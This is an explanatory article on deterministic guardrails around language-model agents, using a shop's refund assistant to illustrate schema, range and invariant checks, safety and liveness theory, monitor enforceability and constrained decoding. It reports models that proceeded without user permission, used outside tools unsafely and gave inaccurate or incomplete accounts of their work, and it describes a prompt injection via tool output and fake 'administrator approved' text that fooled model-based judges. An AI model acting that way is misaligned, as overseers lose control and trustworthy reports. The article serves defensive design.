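# Deterministic guardrails around language-model components: schema, range and invariant checks, hard stops and rollback

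## What a deterministic guardrail is and why it sits outside the model

A deterministic guardrail is hand-written code that stands between a language model and the systems that the model's output would affect. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and on its own it produces only text. In a product, other software reads that text and acts on it. For example, the model can write a *tool call*, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. If the tool call requests a refund of 60 dollars on order 7731, a payment program sends the money. The *language-model component* is the part of the system where a model produces output for other software. A *proposal* is an output or tool call that the system has not yet carried out.

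Many systems carry out a model's proposals with little or no checking. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, call this "direct execution authority" and give the example of a model that misreads its environment and orders a cloud provider to shut down a critical database server. The command is valid in form, and a log would record the loss only after it happened. They propose adding a *gate*, a point in the code where the system checks a proposal and either allows or rejects it before it takes effect.

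The host program intercepts the tool call before it reaches the tool and treats it as untrusted data. The gate looks up the relevant facts in the system's own records and checks the call and those facts against its rules. If the verdict is "allow", separate software executes the call. Otherwise, nothing outside the program changes. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) work this way for an airline's booking system. They read the database but don't write to it, use no other model, and return either permission or a rejection with a structured reason. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) defines the gate as a mathematical function of the proposed call, the facts drawn from trusted records and the history of earlier calls. Its only values are "allow" and "deny", and the same inputs always give the same verdict. A language model usually lacks this property because it picks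 its words by a random draw and can give conflicting answers to the same request.

Engineers built gates long before there were language models. An interlock keeps a machine from running until a required condition holds, so that a press will not close while its guard is open. Design by contract, which Bertrand Meyer described from 1986 in connection with his programming language Eiffel, applied a similar idea to software by giving each routine a precondition that must hold before it runs, a postcondition that holds afterwards, and invariants that stay true throughout. Meyer's scheme assumes that the caller meets the precondition, and programmers often switch the checks off in the released product to save time. A gate around a language model follows a stricter variant, in which the receiving side checks every call itself, in live operation. Functional safety, the discipline behind industrial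 standards such as IEC 61508, adds a procedure for identifying hazards, deciding how much each protective function must reduce the risk, and verifying that it does. Accident records show that many interlock accidents began when an operator deliberately bypassed the device.

### The refund assistant

For example, an online shop might use a language model for its customer-service chat. The model reads the customer's messages and looks up orders. The only consequential action it can propose is a refund, for which it supplies an order number, an amount and a reason. Only the software behind the gate, not the model, has credentials for the payment system.

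A customer paid $84 for order 7731, and the shop has already refunded $50 of that. No single refund may exceed $100, and the total refunded on an order may not exceed what the customer paid. The gate runs three checks in turn and stops at the first failure.

| Proposed refund on order 7731 | Schema check: is the amount a number? | Range check: is it at most $100? | Invariant: do refunds stay within $84? | Verdict |
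|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sixty dollars", as text | fails | not run | not run | rejected |
| $840 | passes | fails | not run | rejected |
| $60 | passes | passes | fails: 50 + 60 = 110 | rejected |
| $30, for damage that never happened | passes | passes | passes: 50 + 30 = 80 | allowed |

A *schema check* tests whether an output has the required fields, types and structure. It rejects "sixty dollars" because the payment program needs a number. A *range check* tests one value against set bounds or a list of allowed values, and it stops the $840 proposal, which looks like a slipped decimal point. The $60 proposal would be fine on an order with no earlier refund, but here it breaks an *invariant*, a condition that must hold across several fields, records or steps. The gate can detect this only by reading the order's history. Sankar and colleagues likewise distinguish whether a call is permitted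 from whether it is well-formed, because permission may depend on the state of the database, on earlier actions, or on what the customer has approved.

For the $30 refund, the customer falsely claimed that a lamp had arrived cracked, and the model accepted the claim. The gate let the refund through because every number was in order. The shop's database doesn't record the condition of a lamp after delivery, so no comparison in the gate could have caught this.

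### Why instructions to the model are not enough

The shop could also put its rule, "Never refund more than the customer paid," in the *prompt*, the text that a model receives before and during a conversation. It probably should, since the instruction will make bad proposals rarer. But the model processes the instruction as text, along with the customer's complaint and the order details, so the instruction only changes the odds of each output and doesn't guarantee that the model will compare 110 with 84.

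Sankar and colleagues tested five open Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under a policy written in plain language. They turned the enforceable part of the policy into code for a gate that blocks calls that break its rules. Without the gate, the models executed at least 33 calls that broke the coded rules and changed the database, even though they had been given the policy. With the gate, they executed none. That result is nearly guaranteed, because the gate blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation. The count without the gate is more informative, though it comes from fairly small models.

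A newer model does not always behave more safely than the one before it. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as better than the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, regressed. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, published on 28 September, OpenAI dropped the model's October release. The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe, and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done.

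In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gives an explanation that suggests this was more than a one-off slip. She describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. If training involves this trade-off, a more persistent model may well overstep more, and nobody can infer its behaviour from the version number. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after the cancellation. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's own documentation, which says the model is similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles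 when reporting on its work.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one company's internal tests, the news reports give no failure rates, and the company caught the fault before customers had the model. It also does not show whether hand-written checks are the right remedy. But it weakens the case for waiting for a model good enough to need no outside limit. A shop that replaces its model every few months can keep the same gate, including the $84 ceiling on order 7731. The shop also gets a record of what happened that does not rely on the model's description of its own actions.

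### Learned guardrails and hand-written ones

Some guardrails outside the model are learned rather than deterministic. A *learned guardrail* is a trained classifier or a second language model that judges an output, and it can err on cases nobody listed. *guardscope* (2026) gives Llama Guard as an example of a model dedicated to screening inputs and outputs, and describes others that reason over an agent's whole sequence of actions. Unlike the three checks above, a learned guardrail can deal with language. For example, it might detect that the customer's story about the lamp has changed between messages.

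A drawback of a model-based guardrail such as Llama Guard is that its verdict depends on wording. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. Llama Guard's verdict on that command will depend on the surrounding text, but what matters is that the deletion can't be undone, which is true regardless of the text. A hand-written rule can test for the command itself.

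A product's name often doesn't show whether its guardrails are deterministic or learned. NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for programming a sequence of checks, but according to AgentTrust the conditions in those checks may be keyword matches or calls to a language-model classifier. Rules drafted by a model are another borderline case. Sankar and colleagues let a language model draft their rules, then reviewed and corrected the drafts by hand and froze the result for the whole experiment. The useful test is what runs when the guardrail makes a decision. The guardrail is learned if a trained model runs then, while code that people reviewed and froze beforehand behaves as a deterministic guardrail, even if a language model wrote the first draft.

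### How good the reasons for non-learned checks are

A hand-written check has four commonly cited advantages, each with some qualifications: it gives the same verdict each time, people can audit it, it uses few resources, and persuasive text does not change its verdict.

Sankar and colleagues replayed the logs of their runs and reproduced all 7,720 of the gate's decisions. Engineers need this repeatability when a customer disputes a refusal, or when somebody changes a rule and wants to know what else changed. A classifier with frozen weights can also return the same answer to the same input, but its score may shift if the complaint about order 7731 is rephrased, while 50 + 60 remains 110. More important, a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. If the programmer compares each refund with the amount paid and forgets to add the earlier refunds, the gate finds that 60 is less than 84 and allows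 the refund every time.

The claim about auditing is better supported. Sankar and colleagues covered 43 tools with 45 rules in 583 lines of code, which a reviewer can read in an afternoon or two. No one can read a neural network that way. Each denial also lists the rules that failed. The system that He and Yu describe goes further by logging every proposal with its evaluation, the action taken and a cryptographic fingerprint of the data the gate used, so that an auditor can replay the decision later. Reading a rule shows what it checks, but the reader still has to work out what it omits. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and proved that the gate follows them exactly. They concede that the proofs cannot catch a mistake made in translating the plain-language policy into rules.

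A deterministic check takes little time and compute to run. In their prototype for cloud infrastructure, He and Yu measured a median added delay of 12.4 milliseconds, which a customer waiting for a refund would not notice. OpenAI, by contrast, says that the misalignment monitoring it added to all tool-using traffic of GPT-6 Astra has a "significant compute cost". A deterministic gate mainly takes people's time, because they have to write the rules, connect them to reliable data and revise them whenever the shop changes its terms.

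Persuasion cannot change the result of comparing 110 with 84. Sankar and colleagues describe a retail exchange in which an instruction planted in a tool's output leads the model to try to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The gate denies the call because the customer has not confirmed it and the card is not on the account. A claim in the text that the customer has already agreed has no effect, because the gate checks for a confirmation record. Persuasive text can still get past the gate by leading the model to make a false proposal that breaks no rule, as the story of the cracked lamp did, or by corrupting the records the gate checks. In the experiments, a separate language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and sometimes produced wrong confirmations, which the gate accepted.

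Sankar and colleagues state that this protection holds only if the rules are right, the data reflect the true state of the system, and every call with consequences passes through the gate. The third condition is why the gate sits outside the model and only the software behind it has the payment credentials. If the refund assistant could reach the payment system by another route, it could make payments that the gate hadn't checked.

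### What two imperfect layers let through

A model that mostly follows the rules and a check that catches most violations form two layers. Multiplying their error rates gives a rough estimate of how often a violation gets past both. Suppose the refund assistant makes 10,000 proposals and 2% of them, or 200, violate a rule. If the check misses 10% of those violations, 20 get through, or 0.2% of all proposals.

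The multiplication is valid only if the 10% miss rate holds for the violations this model actually commits. Suppose the shop measured its gate on a test set in which 90% of the violations were wrong amounts and 10% were refunds for damage that never happened. The gate catches every wrong amount and none of the false damage claims, so its miss rate on the test set is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1, or 10%. In live operation, the model seldom gets an amount wrong but often approves refunds for false damage claims, and the violations split evenly between the two types. The miss rate is now 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 50%, and 100 of the 200 violations get through. The gate hasn't changed, but a larger share of the model's violations are now the type it can't catch. Improving the model's arithmetic tends to increase that share, because it removes errors the gate would have caught.

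A learned guardrail behind the gate helps to the extent that its blind spots are different. If it missed 10% of the remaining 100, only 10 would get through, but the figure could be 80 if it also accepts the story the assistant accepted. He and Yu report that their policy rules blocked 93% of unsafe proposals and that a second check, on whether a proposal fits the model's stated justification, rejected the other 7%. They tested their own prototype on their own benchmark, so the combined 100% may not carry over to other systems. Sankar and colleagues had a language model review the conversations in which their gate was active. It flagged breaches of requirements that the coded rules did not cover, but it also flagged 18 legitimate activations of phone roaming because it overlooked trusted data showing that the line was abroad. A guardrail with that record is better suited to adding rejections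 or sending cases to a person than to overruling the gate, as when the refunds on order 7731 come to $110.

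## Turning hazards into rules that code can decide

A gate stops only proposals that someone has written a rule against, so building one starts with a list of harms. The shop's list might include refunding more than a customer spent, sending money to someone who didn't place the order, refunding damage that never happened, and failing to refund a customer who returned the goods. The shop can find more harms by asking, for each action its software can execute, what would happen if the action went to the wrong person, had the wrong value, happened twice, or never happened.

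The gate can't test for these outcomes directly, because it has only the proposal and the records it can read. So the shop rewrites each harm as a condition that a proposal must meet. For example, "We paid back more than the customer spent" becomes "the proposed amount plus all earlier refunds on the order is at most the amount paid". The shop then sorts the conditions by what the code needs to check them.

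| Rule for the refund assistant | What a verdict depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is above zero and at most $100 | The amount in the proposal | Proposal alone |
| The order belongs to the logged-in customer | The order record and the login session | Current state |
| The parcel arrived no more than 30 days ago | The carrier's delivery date and the server's clock | Current state |
| Refunds on an order never exceed the amount paid | The payment and all earlier refunds on the order | History |
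| No customer receives more than $200 in refunds in a day | Today's refunds to that customer, and the clock | History |
| No refund goes out after the customer disputes the charge with the bank | The bank's dispute notices | History |
| A refund for damage goes out only if the goods arrived damaged | An assessment of the goods or the customer's story | Judgement |
| Every returned parcel eventually leads to a refund | Events that haven't happened yet | None of these |

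The rules from the $100 limit down to the bank dispute are *state-decidable*, meaning code can decide them from the proposal, the recorded history and trusted system data, without interpretation. Whether a rule needs "state" or "history" depends partly on what the system records. If the payment system keeps a running total for each order, the gate needs only that total (50 for order 7731), not a list of past transactions. Keeping such records doesn't help code decide the damage rule, as in the case of the cracked lamp.

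Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured how much this sorting matters. They gave a model purchasing projects that ran for up to a few dozen exchanges. Some steps had prerequisites, the client cancelled others midway, and the model was to perform each step only once unless told to redo it. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3-235B got 38% of the projects entirely right when given only the conversation, 55% with an accurate checklist in the prompt, 84% with an explicit instruction at each turn, and 98% with a gate that refused steps that broke these rules. In one episode, the checklist showed a step as done, but the model booked it again when the user mentioned it without ordering a redo. With reasoning on, the gate no longer did significantly better than the instructions.

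The result reversed on PM-Bench, a benchmark in which the model has to recognise from free text when to act. There, Zhang and colleagues' gate enforced a model's reading of the text, so a poor reading could block good actions as well as bad ones. A 35-billion-parameter agent did worse with the gate than with the conversation alone.

### Safety and liveness

The gate can't check the rule that every returned parcel eventually leads to a refund, though for a different reason than with the damage rule. Better evidence wouldn't help, because a refund that hasn't come today may still come tomorrow. The refund rule is what Leslie Lamport in 1977 called a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens, so no finite series of events can rule it out. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and any violation shows at some finite step.

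*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives formal definitions. Here, P(σ) means that the run σ satisfies the rule, where a run is a finite or infinite sequence of actions. The notation σ′ ⪯ σ means that σ begins with σ′.

- Safety: if P(σ) is false, there is a finite σ′ ⪯ σ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that begins with σ′.
- Liveness: for every finite σ, there is a run τ that begins with σ such that P(τ) is true.

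The cap on total refunds is a safety property. Once the $60 refund on order 7731 is sent, the total exceeds the limit, and recovering the money later doesn't undo the violation. By contrast, however long the returned parcel has gone without a refund, one can still be issued.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. The rule "the refund goes out within 14 days" is broken at an identifiable moment, when day 14 ends without a payment. A gate still can't enforce this rule by refusing proposals, because a refusal doesn't send the refund.

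Many requirements combine the two kinds. "Each returned parcel leads to exactly one refund" means that there are never two refunds and that there is eventually one. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every property of individual runs splits into a safety part and a liveness part in this way. The shop can use the gate to block a second refund, and a scheduled program to find returns that haven't been refunded and alert the staff.

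### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and ending the program when the next step would break a rule. This is because such a monitor checks each run on its own, has no information about later steps, and must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

A gate that checks one run at a time cannot enforce rules that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For example, to enforce "the assistant offers the same refund whatever the customer's name", the gate would need the refund the model would have proposed under another name. Schneider makes this point about information flow, meaning whether one value in a program influences another.

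His example of an online payment has a direct counterpart in the shop. A customer pays for a service, and the monitor prevents the provider from doing anything except deliver it, but the provider can still do nothing. The monitor can't guarantee delivery, because after any finite run without a delivery, one could still happen later.

Monitors can't enforce even some safety properties. A monitor can halt a program but not the clock, so it can't limit how many seconds pass without service. It can limit the number of execution steps, because halting the program also stops the count. Schneider also showed that monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules together, so the shop can write and test its rules separately. Enforcing a stricter rule always enforces a looser one too, but it also stops acceptable runs. In the extreme case, a gate that refuses every refund prevents all overpayments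 but also blocks every valid refund.

Schneider's monitor can only end the program. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress actions, insert them, or do both, and called the last kind *edit automata*. In their example, anyone who takes apples at a market must also pay for them. The automaton holds back "take three apples" while the program continues as if it had happened. If the program's next action is to pay, the automaton releases both actions together. Otherwise, it issues a warning and drops the purchase, so outside observers never see the apples taken.

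Ligatti and colleagues proved that, for runs that end, an edit automaton can enforce any property of a single run by withholding actions until they form an acceptable run. For runs that may go on forever, they showed that it can enforce essentially every safety property that code can check and some liveness properties.

But it works only if the monitor can delay an action without anyone noticing. A monitor can't, for example, wait to see the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. Ligatti and colleagues found that edit automata can again enforce only safety properties when the monitor must pass on each acceptable action before considering the next and the program may attempt any sequence of actions. Language-model agents are often in this position. A model that calls a tool usually waits for the result before writing its next message, so delaying the call stalls the conversation.

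### Gates in front of irreversible actions

Ray's July 2026 preprint, *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts this theory to agents whose tool calls can't be undone. Unlike Schneider's monitor, Ray's gate can block one action and let the agent continue. It reads the history of executed actions, the newly proposed action, and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts from an outside source.

Let P be the set of acceptable infinite sequences of actions, and let Good(P) be the set of finite histories that can still continue into a sequence in P. A gate is *sound* if it never lets the rule be broken, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence that obeys the rule. Ray calls a gate that is both an effective enforcer. Provided that P contains at least one sequence, his theorem for gates in general is:

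A property P is effectively enforceable if and only if P is a safety property and a program can decide, for every finite history h, whether h is in Good(P).

That program is assumed to have access to the outside facts. Ray proves the main version of the result for a narrower class of gates, which store a fixed number of values and keep a counter for each recipient or similar key. A remark extends the result to any gate that a computer can run.

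One direction of the proof also shows how to build the gate. After history h, the gate allows action a exactly when h followed by a is still in Good(P). On order 7731, it allows the $30 refund but not the $60 refund, because only the $30 refund keeps the history in Good(P). The gate is sound because the executed history starts in Good(P) and every allowed action keeps it there. A sequence that obeys the rule never leaves Good(P), so the gate never interferes with it.

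For the other direction, suppose that P is not a safety property. Then there is an unacceptable sequence x, and every opening stretch of it can be continued into an acceptable sequence. The gate must allow the first action of x, because an acceptable sequence starts the same way and a transparent gate can't interfere with acceptable sequences. The same reasoning applies to every later action, so the gate allows all of x and isn't sound. Finally, an effective gate can decide whether a history is acceptable, since we can run the history through it one action at a time and check whether it blocks any.

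Ray's write-up has a gap where the gate has allowed all of x. He defines soundness as never letting through a finite history that is beyond saving. Since x contains no such history, a gate that allows x meets his definition. The argument works if soundness also requires any infinite executed sequence to belong to P, much as Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor's whole output to satisfy the rule. The theorem then holds and agrees with the older results.

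Ray's counterexample is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate blocks a proposed payment, it interferes with the acceptable sequence "pay, confirm". If it allows the payment, the agent may keep looking up orders forever without confirming, and the gate can't retrieve the money. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation came, but a gate that must decide immediately can't.

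The shop can often avoid this problem by reversing the order. "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and the gate only has to check its records for the confirmation. But the new rule forbids paying first and confirming a minute later, which the original allows, and it no longer requires a confirmation afterwards. The shop has to decide whether an earlier confirmation serves its purpose.

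Ray applies the theorem to an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three policies. One is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. The gate keeps a counter for each pair of recipient k and day w and allows a transfer of v only if

> spent(k, w) + v ≤ c,

where c is the cap. With a cap of $200 and $150 already sent today, a further $60 would make $210, so the gate blocks it. Another policy is that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access. This takes a single stored flag, at least if the user revokes access with a button. If the user types "please stop" into the chat, some program first has to interpret the message.

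The remaining policy is never to email personal data to a recipient who isn't on an approved list. Code can check whether the recipient is on the list, but deciding whether the email contains personal data requires a judgement about language. The theorem would cover this policy too if that judgement were always correct, but in practice a model makes it and is sometimes wrong.

Ray's experiments suggest how serious such mistakes can be, though they tested a different judgement, whether an instruction is a legitimate task or part of an attack. He had 23 model-based judges score 132 instructions and set their thresholds with a statistical procedure that limits missed attacks. With a limit of 5%, every judge blocked everything. With a limit of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, still blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. The sample contained only 35 attacks and the judges saw short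 instructions without context, so a larger test with more context might allow thresholds that block fewer legitimate instructions. At a fixed threshold, he also added a short text claiming that an administrator had approved the action, which raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

### Who supplies the inputs

The theorem takes the facts that reach the gate as given. In a real system, a rule is only as reliable as the source of its inputs. Suppose the shop adds a field called "goods damaged" to the refund proposal, and the gate allows a damage refund only if the field is true. The check is deterministic, but the model fills in the field, so the code tests only the model's claim about the lamp. A customer whose messages lead the model to set the field to true gets the refund even if the lamp is intact, and the log will show that the request passed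 a damage check.

The gate can safely use the fields in the model's proposal that describe the action itself. If the proposal gives the amount as $60, the payment program will pay $60, so a test of that number is a test of what will happen. Other fields, such as "goods damaged: true", "customer verified" or "manager approved", are claims about the world and may be false. The shop can identify which fields are claims and look for an independent source for each one.

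Such sources often exist. The customer's identity can come from the login session, so the model can't refund somebody else's order by changing a name in the proposal. The date can come from the server's clock. Ray makes a trusted clock a condition of the daily transfer cap. If the model supplied the date, each transfer could start a new day with a new $200 limit. For damage, the warehouse can inspect returned goods and record the result. The rule then becomes "no damage refund without a warehouse record of damage". A person still has to judge the damage, but the gate can look up the result without relying on the model.

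Zhang and colleagues built their gate on the same principle. It counts a purchasing step as done only when the system holds a receipt with the step's completion code and the current work-order number, regardless of whether the model claims to have finished the step.

The shop has to know who can write to each field that the gate reads, because a value isn't trustworthy just because it is in a database. If the refund assistant can add notes to an order, and the gate later reads "customer sent photo of damage" from those notes, the gate is still relying on the model's claim. Schneider requires the monitor's input to be complete as well as correct, and a record with no false entries can still be incomplete. If the shop's branches enter their refunds only at night, the gate may read $50 in refunds on order 7731 in the afternoon when the true total is already $80.

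### Errors in translating the policy

Even with good data, the code may not match the policy's intent. "Customers can return goods within 30 days" leaves unclear whether the 30 days start with the order or the delivery. If the policy meant delivery but the programmer counts from the order, a customer whose parcel took two weeks loses almost half the return period, and the gate blocks valid refunds. Other mistakes let violations through. If the code counts a promotional voucher as part of the "amount paid", someone who paid $60 and used a $24 voucher can get $84 back in cash through refunds that each satisfy the cap.

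A rule may also correctly restrict the action it names but miss other ways to do the same thing. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must send no messages after it has read a file. The code's definition of "send" must cover every way to send a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". In the shop, a limit on the refund tool doesn't restrict store credit, discount codes or free replacements. If the assistant later gains a tool for any of these, the shop can lose money through it without breaking a refund rule. A rule about all value that leaves the shop on an order would cover these routes too.

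Work by Zhang and colleagues gives a sense of the size of such errors. They had the model itself extract the steps and prerequisites from the written project plan, without human correction. Then they ran a trivial program that attempted every step the user mentioned and left all refusals to the gate. It scored 1.00 with the true rules and 0.99 with the extracted ones. The loss was small, but the plans came from templates and listed each step explicitly, which few returns policies do. Their gate also used a trained model at each turn to match the user's words to a step. This matcher was right on at least 99.7% of turns in the purchasing projects, but relying on it makes the gate partly a learned guardrail by the test from the previous section.

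Schneider recommends working out what the formal rule implies, by logical proof or by running the rule on scenarios, and comparing the result with the informal requirement. The shop could test scenarios with little effort. Before anyone writes code, the people responsible for the returns policy would agree on verdicts for a few dozen invented cases, including a late parcel, a voucher and an order with two earlier refunds. If the code later gives a different verdict on a case, either the code has a bug or the policy left a question open.

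Software can do part of this review, within limits that Ray sets out. It can check whether a set of rules can ever block anything, which is useful because a rule that never fires is probably a mistake. If the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether each is zero, no program can answer this question in every case. Ray proves that a program can always answer it for a restricted class of rules, in which counters only go up and each is compared with a fixed number. The memory needed stays manageable as the rules grow. This class includes the daily transfer cap and the ban on sending after revocation. The $200 daily limit on refunds also fits, but the cap on order 7731 doesn't fit as written, because the amount paid differs from order to order. These limits don't affect the gate in live operation, where it only has to compare two numbers.

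## Schema checks on the form of an output

The gate first checks whether a refund proposal has the form that the payment program expects. Systems usually exchange such proposals in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, as in `{"order_id": "7731", "amount": 60, "reason": "damaged"}`. JSON Schema is a standard language for describing which JSON texts are acceptable. A schema for the refund proposal could be:

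```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$"},
    "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 100},
    "reason": {"type": "string", "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "returned"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

`type` sets the kind of value. At the top level it requires an object, meaning a set of named fields. Under `amount` it requires a number, so the strings `"sixty dollars"` and `"60"` both fail. `properties` lists the fields and the rules for each. These fields are optional unless they are also listed under `required`, so without the `required` line an empty object would pass. JSON Schema allows unlisted fields by default. Setting `additionalProperties` to false rejects any output that adds a field such as `"manager_approved": true`, which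 another program might treat as a real approval.

The keyword `pattern` holds a regular expression, a compact notation for sets of strings. Here `^[0-9]{4}$` matches exactly four digits. The `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the string, and without them "refund 77315" would pass because it contains four digits in a row. The keyword `enum` lists the only values a field may have. The keywords `exclusiveMinimum` and `maximum` keep the amount above 0 and no higher than 100. These two are range checks that the schema can express, and the next section covers how to choose such bounds.

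A schema can't refer to the shop's records, and it also has no way to add up two fields or check that they agree.

### Validating a finished output

One way to use the schema is to put it in the prompt, let the model write freely, and run a validator on the finished text. A validator is a program that compares the JSON with the schema. It works with any model and can run in the gate alongside the shop's other rules. If the text fails, the system can reject the proposal or return the error to the model for another try.

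Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested this arrangement on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models answered questions in three steps, each with its own schema written in Pydantic, a Python data-validation library. Of 3,997 attempts, 28.2% failed validation. This average is a poor guide to any one model because Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures. Its failure rate was 66.1%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

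In 681 of the failures, the model had wrapped its JSON in a Markdown code fence, the rows of backticks that chat programs use to display code. When Verma stripped the fences and validated the contents again, only 48.0% passed. Most of the rest contained text that was too long. The validator had stopped at the fence and didn't report the length, so a model that received its error message could remove the fence and fail again. A gate that strips the fence before validating can report the excess length the first time.

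Some failures point to a badly chosen schema. One schema capped answers at 400 characters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes wrote 417 to 500. When Verma revalidated the model's 178 stored outputs with higher caps, failures fell from 28 to 10. In another case, a GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into the identifier `888_7th_avenue`, which broke a rule that identifiers start with a letter. The shop would make a similar mistake if it required order numbers to have four digits, because the schema would block every refund from order 10000 onward.

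### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model generates its output. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a feature that makes a model's output follow the developer's schema, whereas the company's earlier "JSON mode" guaranteed only valid JSON. An early version of Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of a similar feature, gives an example much like the shop's, in which a booking system needs a whole number of passengers but the model might supply the word "two" without enforcement.

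A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter to this loop:

1. Before the model starts, a program called an engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow any given beginning. After `{"order_id": "77`, for example, the grammar allows only a digit.
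2. Before each new token, the engine computes a mask. It gives every token t a value m(t), which is 1 if a valid ending still exists after t and 0 if none does.
3. The engine sets the probability of each blocked token to zero and renormalises the others, meaning that it scales them up until they add to 1 again.
4. The software samples a token from the new probabilities, adds it to the text, and goes back to step 2. The grammar allows the model to end only when the object is complete.

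If p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, the renormalised probability is

> p′(t) = m(t) · p(t) / Σᵤ m(u) · p(u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Suppose the model has just written `"amount": ` and gives 60% to a quotation mark, the start of "sixty dollars", 30% to the digit 6 and 10% to the digit 8. The mask blocks the quotation mark and leaves 40%. After renormalising, the 6 has 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%, and the 8 has 25%. The amount will now be a number, but the mask contains no information about which number is right.

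The filter can make a model slower or faster. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several engines with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On simple tool calls, the model needed about 15 milliseconds per token without constraints, 30 with the engine Outlines and 6 with the engine Guidance. Guidance saves time by filling in text that the schema fixes completely, such as field names, without running the model for each token.

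A mask can also change the answer. Suppose the engine enforces the $100 maximum and the model writes one digit at a time. Without the mask, the model would write 450 with a probability of 89.1%, 45 with 0.9% and 60 with 10%. If the shop let it write freely and discarded everything above 100, 60 would make up 92% of what remained (0.100 / 0.109). With the mask, the first digit is still a 4 in 90% of cases, because a 4 can lead to a valid amount. After "45" the mask blocks another digit, so the model ends the number there. As a result, 90% of the proposals are for $45, which the model would write only 0.9% of the time without the mask. On an order with no earlier refunds, $45 may pass every later check, whereas a validator would have rejected the $450 and recorded the error. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park et al., 2024) describes this kind of distortion.

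### Where the guarantee has gaps

If the shop rents its model from a provider, the engine runs on the provider's computers and the shop can't inspect it. The gate should therefore also validate every finished proposal, which takes little effort. The engine's guarantee is weaker than it sounds, partly because engines don't support all of JSON Schema.

Geng and colleagues tested six engines and services on almost 10,000 schemas, mostly from real software. They distinguish three measures of how many schemas an engine covers:

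- *Declared coverage* is the share of schemas that the engine processes without an error.
- *Empirical coverage* is the share for which the outputs in the experiment complied with the schema.
- *True coverage* is the share for which the engine permits exactly the outputs that the schema permits. Geng and colleagues define it but don't measure it, because a schema can allow infinitely many outputs.

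The table gives some results for 1,707 simple tool-call schemas and for 1,240 large schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields each.

| Engine | Tool calls, declared | Tool calls, empirical | Large schemas, declared | Large schemas, empirical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (schema in the prompt) | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
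| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |

The shop's schema is about as small as those for tool calls, on which all of these options did fairly well. OpenAI's service accepted few of the large schemas, but its outputs complied with all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69% of the large schemas but produced compliant outputs for only 28%. The engines ran with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and OpenAI's service with a larger one, so their compliance rates aren't directly comparable. Geng and colleagues also generated only one output per schema and counted any that took too long as a failure. The OpenAI figures date from early 2025, and the service may accept more schemas now.

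Geng and colleagues call an engine *under-constrained* if it allows outputs that the schema forbids. This fault can go unnoticed, whereas an engine that rejects a schema alerts the programmer. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, XGrammar failed to compile a schema in only 3 categories but was under-constrained in 38. Guidance had compile errors in 25 categories and was under-constrained in 1. If an engine ignored `maximum` without an error, an $840 refund would reach the gate even though the schema forbids it.

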